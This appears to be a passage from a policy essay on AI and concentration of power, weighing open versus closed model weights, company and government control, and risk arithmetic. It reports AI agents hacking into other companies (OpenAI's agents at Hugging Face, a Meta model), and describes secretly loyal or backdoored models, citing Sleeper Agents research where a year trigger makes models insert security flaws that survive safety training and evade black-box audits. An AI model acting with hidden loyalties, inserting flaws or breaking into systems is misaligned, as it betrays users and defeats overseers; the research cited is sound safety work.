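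The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model would pass the government's tests, be deployed, and act for them only at the right moment. If AI systems help develop their successors, the model could build the same loyalty into them.

Researchers have tested parts of this idea on a small scale. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), another Anthropic team gave a model a concealed goal and asked four groups of researchers to find it. The three groups that had the weights and the training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send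 the model requests as a customer would, did not.

Outsiders may therefore be able to find a hidden loyalty, but they need more access than closed developers usually give. Open-weight developers provide the weights, though often not the training data. Publishing a model also spreads anything its developer hid in it. The many models derived from Alibaba's Qwen have different owners, but any of them could have inherited a flaw from the base model.

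The last danger Davidson and his co-authors describe is exclusive access. Company leaders or senior officials could keep the most capable system for themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning until they were strong enough to take over. This becomes more likely if AI automates AI research, because a project with a small lead could quickly widen it.

All three dangers require more than a capable model. A company has no army, and a government has to buy, test and deploy military robots before anyone can turn them against it, which normally takes years and leaves records. Employees can also leak a plot or refuse to take part while the company still needs them. These obstacles make it hard to imagine a software company staging a sudden coup any time soon. They offer less protection against a head of government who already commands the armed forces and can order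 companies to cooperate.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against misuse inside AI companies, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing the best systems with several independent bodies. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A government could do all of this without anyone publishing a model's weights.

### What Amodei and Altman fear

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, ranks the actors he thinks might use AI to seize or hold power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with strong AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward for him.

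Amodei notes that AI companies control data centres and frontier models and know best how to use them. Some also reach hundreds of millions of people, whom he says they could try to brainwash. The companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do would be illegal. He still doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders, is adequate. He suggests that companies might publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, use their products for propaganda, or let individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability.

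The ranking is convenient for Anthropic, since it puts three kinds of government ahead of companies. But a chief executive gains little by saying that firms like his could become a danger to the public, so that admission deserves more weight than his warnings about competitors. The promises he suggests would be voluntary, and outsiders would struggle to check some of them.

Amodei also worries about a runaway advantage, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next and the leader becomes hard to catch. He applies this to authoritarian countries, but it would work equally well for a company or the United States. His main defence is for democracies to get ahead and stay ahead, which would guard against one concentration of power by creating another. He recognises this risk and wants firm limits at home. He fears that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's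 cooperation, which he describes as too few "fingers on the button", and suggests oversight from outside the executive branch.

Supporters of open weights could use one of his arguments for their own case. He writes that even if several powers balanced one another, each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with. Supporters could reply that people should therefore have powerful AI. A government that controls the data centres on its territory could still stop people from running a model the size of Kimi K3, but it would find it much harder to remove smaller models from home computers.

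In February 2026 Amodei told an Indian podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in his industry, which he said had come about "almost by accident", Fortune (2026) reported. Chance may have determined who ended up in charge, but the scaling laws favoured expensive training, which made it likely that only a few people would be.

Altman has given similar warnings. Sharma's *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres* quotes his prediction that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, though he said OpenAI could be wrong. PC Gamer reported that in April, after an alleged arson attack on his home, Altman wrote of a "ring of power" dynamic in which the idea of being the one to control AGI (artificial general intelligence) "makes people do crazy things".

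Later that month, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that a handful of companies could control superintelligence, or people could hold power in a decentralised way, which he thinks much better. He wants key decisions to be made through democratic processes, not only by AI companies. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), warned in *Built for broad benefit* against power concentrating in governments or individuals as well as companies. They also supported an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

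Their plan includes giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". That would spread the use of AI very widely, but not control over it if the AGI ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could still change it or take it away. The same plan aims for AI systems to do a significant share of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If Davidson and his co-authors are right, that is when one company's lead could start to grow quickly. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* raises a further problem with Altman's appeal to democracy, since OpenAI has lobbied against legislatures' attempts to regulate AI.

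In an August interview, which TechRadar identifies as one on David Senra's podcast, Altman added that fear could concentrate power. He said some people are so worried about losing control of AI that they feel "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE took this as a reference to Amodei. Altman's concern is plausible, since governments have often gained lasting powers in emergencies. But in his April principles he said he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give up some empowerment for more resilience. He and Amodei therefore seem to differ over how much liberty to trade, and when.

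### Who could use Mythos and Fable

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic first offered Mythos to an exclusive group of users, then later released Fable to the public with the same underlying abilities but more guardrails and filters. A private company thus decided which organisations could use one of the world's most capable models in full. This is a mild form of exclusive access, because Mythos was publicly known and had outside users, whereas the plotters in *AI-Enabled Coups* keep their best system to a few insiders. But in both cases, the people controlling the system would decide who else could use it.

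Anthropic also set new terms for everyone else. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. It acknowledges that this has hurt it with customers, and that many users find the safeguards too broad. Customers knew about these terms, but a closed developer could also deliberately make a model worse at a particular kind of work without telling anyone, and a customer who got poor answers would have trouble proving the cause.

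The events of June 2026 showed that the US government had more power over Mythos 5 and Fable 5 than Anthropic did. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described it as an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

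The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and said the method had exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a stake in the dispute, but the government did not publish its own account. The company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law with a fair and transparent process. It argued that the standard behind this order would stop every frontier company from releasing new models.

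The government restored access in stages. It first let Anthropic offer Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that general access to Fable would return. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Bove reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release and to assign research teams to government priorities. The state therefore decided who regained access first, and the dispute left it with more influence over Anthropic's future models.

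The order worked within hours because one company held the weights. A similar letter to Moonshot about K3 after 27 July would have come too late. Closed models thus give governments a small number of companies they can pressure. That is useful if a model turns out to be dangerous, but it would be equally useful to a leader who wanted to reserve the best AI for loyal agencies.

An earlier dispute shows that a closed developer can also resist a government. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove. Like soldiers whose cooperation a ruler needs, Anthropic could refuse to help. Its power was limited, because the Pentagon could punish the company and look for another supplier. The developer of an open-weight model has even less power, because any government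 can use the model for surveillance without asking once the weights are public.

### The arithmetic of many holders

The fear about dispersal rests on simple probability. If each of n people who hold a dangerous model has an independent chance p of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Each holder then has a 99.99% chance of causing no disaster, but the chance that all 10,000 cause none is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 63%.

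| Holders | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

For the total risk across 10,000 holders to stay at 1%, each holder's risk would have to be about one in a million. If the 0.01% risk per holder applied each year and nothing else changed, the total would reach 86% after two years. Nobody can recall the weights, so the risk keeps adding up until defences improve enough to make the model harmless.

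With five holders, each would need a chance of about 18% to produce the same 63%. This explains why people who fear misuse prefer a few careful companies to thousands of unknown users. But large companies have accidents too. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that a Meta model hacked another company days before Zuckerberg's essay appeared. Those break-ins were far from catastrophic, but they show that good intentions don't bring a company's chance down to zero.

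The formula shows why small risks matter when there are many holders, but it is a poor forecast because its assumptions are wrong in ways that change the result enormously.

Almost no one who downloads a model wants to start a pandemic, and most of those who might want to couldn't do the laboratory work. If only ten of the 10,000 holders pose any risk, and each has the same 0.01% chance of starting one, the total risk is 0.1%, but it rises to 65% if each of the ten has a 10% chance. The number of downloads alone is therefore a poor measure of the risk. A skilled group with money matters more than a million hobbyists, and such a group might get what it needs from another model or from its own experts.

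The holders also aren't independent, since they all have the same model. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the model can't help anyone cause a disaster, and a 1% chance that it gives every holder a 1% chance of causing one. Each holder's risk is still 0.01% on average. But the total risk for 10,000 holders is now only about 1%, because a disaster is almost certain in the second case and doesn't happen in the first. Most of the uncertainty here is about the model, not the people, so a good test before release could remove most of the risk. Testers would have much less to find in the 63% version.

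Holders of the models can also use them for defence. If defences stop nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise succeed, the 63% chance falls to 9.5%, and if they stop 99 out of 100, it falls to 1%. Open models probably help defenders more with software than with biological weapons, where defences take much longer to build.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argues more broadly for defence by many people. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, warns of a "permissioned frontier" that only people inside a few companies can study. He argues that safety comes from correcting errors, and that medicine and aviation became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

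Those two fields support only part of his argument. Outsiders did find many of the errors in both, but regulators can ground an aircraft or withdraw a drug when somebody discovers a fault. Someone who finds a dangerous ability in a published model can only warn people. Researchers could also study frontier models under supervised access, without companies publishing the weights. Konwinski has a good reply to that, which is that the companies would then choose their own critics.

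### When one developer can decide for everyone

Dispersed control can cause harm even when everyone means well. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, each estimates whether it would do more good than harm and acts if the estimate is favorable. Only one of them has to act, so whether the action happens depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be too high.

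Publishing a model's weights fits this description well. Suppose that five developers, none of them greedy or malicious, have similar models, and that publishing one would do harm, valued at −1. Each developer's estimate of that value has its own random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging publication to be good. The chance that at least one of the five makes this mistake is 58%, and with ten developers it would be 82%.

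A world with many open-weight developers faces both the curse, which affects the decision to publish a model, and the problem of what the model's many holders do with it afterwards.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position could share their evidence before acting, allow for their own estimate probably being the most optimistic one, or defer to a majority or an institution even when they disagree with it. Competition makes all of these remedies difficult for AI developers, because a company that holds back may lose users to a rival that publishes.

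The same mathematics applies in reverse when too many people hold a veto. If publication would do good worth +1 and each of five reviewers has to approve it, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly refuse. A single regulator avoids both effects, but the decision then depends entirely on that regulator's judgement.

OpenAI's early model GPT-2 illustrates both kinds of error. The company held back the full weights for most of 2019 because it feared misuse. That August, before OpenAI had published them, two young researchers at Brown University released a copy they had trained themselves. As the theory predicts, their release made OpenAI's caution largely pointless, since holding back the weights would not have protected anyone if the model had been dangerous. But the model did little harm, and Altman now calls the original fear "a misplaced worry".

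### Whether followers can check a leader

Supporters of open weights hope that widely available models will stop any company or government from becoming dominant. Their hope depends on how far behind those models are. Suppose that they trail by four months, near the low end of the measured lag, and that capability doubles every four months. Followers then stay exactly one doubling behind. In general, for a lag of L months and a doubling time of T months:

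follower's capability ÷ leader's capability = 2^(−L/T)

| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 6 months | about 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/64 |

The fraction in each cell stays constant, but the absolute gap grows. If capability is measured by the length of task a model can complete, a leader might manage tasks that take a person 32 hours while the follower manages 16. A year later, the figures would be 256 and 128 hours. Capability has no single natural unit, so these ratios only give a sense of scale.

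A model one doubling behind the leader is often good enough. Hugging Face's staff used a model that was several months old to contain an attack by OpenAI's agents. A company that wants to escape a supplier's high prices doesn't need the best model either, and a newspaper or a court could use an older one to examine a government's claims. Once a model is capable enough for these tasks, the leader's extra ability makes little difference to the outcome.

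Open models that trail the leader by a few months are not enough to limit its power when a short lead decides the result. Someone with the first model that can find a new kind of software flaw can exploit the flaw before defenders know about it. The lead matters most if AI speeds up AI research. If the leader's doubling time fell from four months to one while others still took four months to match each advance, open models would drop from half the leader's capability to a sixteenth. Followers could also use AI to speed up their own research, so the lag might shrink. But a leader that wanted to dominate could stop selling its best model, which would prevent others from distilling the model and hide how far ahead the leader was.

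Compute creates a second gap, because the owner of more chips can run more copies of a model. An organisation with 10,000 chips could download the best open-weight model for free, but it could run only a tiny fraction of the copies that OpenAI could run of a similar model. For a job that thousands of AI agents can share, such as searching for flaws in every major program, this difference could matter much more than a four-month lag.

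Followers have a better chance if they act together. OpenAI uses only a small part of the world's AI compute, so the owners of the rest could run open models against it in an emergency. Without open weights, many of them would have chips but no strong model. They would still need to notice the danger in time, agree on what to do and switch their machines over. They would also need to be outside the leader's reach, which is hard if the leader is the government of the country where most of the machines are.

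Open weights are therefore a better check on a company that abuses its position in the market than on a government that uses AI to take power. They give other people tools, but they don't put human soldiers back into an automated army or make a court's orders enforceable. *AI-Enabled Coups* includes measures that address those problems directly, such as military AI that refuses illegal orders.

### Who owns the systems

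Some critics think both camps ignore the main source of power. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (2024) that even the most open AI does not make the industry democratic. Openness can let people inspect, reuse and extend a model, but developers still need compute, data, human labour and software tools, and a few large companies control much of the supply. The paper adds that those companies can benefit when others build on what they release. Meta created PyTorch, a free toolkit that much of the industry uses to train models, so outsiders' work often fits easily into Meta's own systems. The paper also warns that companies use open source's good reputation to argue against regulation.

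Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* applies a similar argument to the events of July 2026. It compares the industry letter on open weights with *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which more than 1,300 people called for an international effort to slow frontier AI. Employees of frontier companies organised the second letter, with support from two AI-policy nonprofits. According to the article, both letters point towards the same two-tier arrangement, in which open models would spread AI through the economy while a few companies kept the most powerful systems and helped write the rules for them.

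This would not require a secret agreement. Both letters assume that AI development will continue under private ownership and that public institutions will pay for and use it. Neither addresses whether the public may refuse the technology in some areas, or gives any power to the workers who label data and review disturbing material, many of whom are in poorer countries. Truthout points out that Nvidia and the three largest cloud companies all signed the open-weights letter. They would keep their infrastructure no matter how many people downloaded the models.

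Truthout's critique shows that access to a model's weights doesn't by itself determine who benefits. An individual can run a small open model, but a large company or a police force can do much more with it because they have data centres, private records and specialists. Truthout worries that open models will therefore expand surveillance. It also accepts the central safety argument against open releases, which is that they can't be reversed.

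Ownership explains a good deal about who profits from AI and who chooses which models to train, but less about the freedom users get from a downloaded model, since they don't need to own any part of the company that made it. Truthout similarly concedes that open weights may give researchers in poorer countries some real independence.

Public ownership would need its own checks. The June order, a single letter that gave no detailed reasons, cut off Anthropic's customers worldwide. If the same government had owned the models, no separate company could have published an objection or refused the Pentagon's request. Ownership by universities, cooperatives or several countries together might avoid this problem, but somebody would still have to pay for the chips and decide who could use the strongest models.
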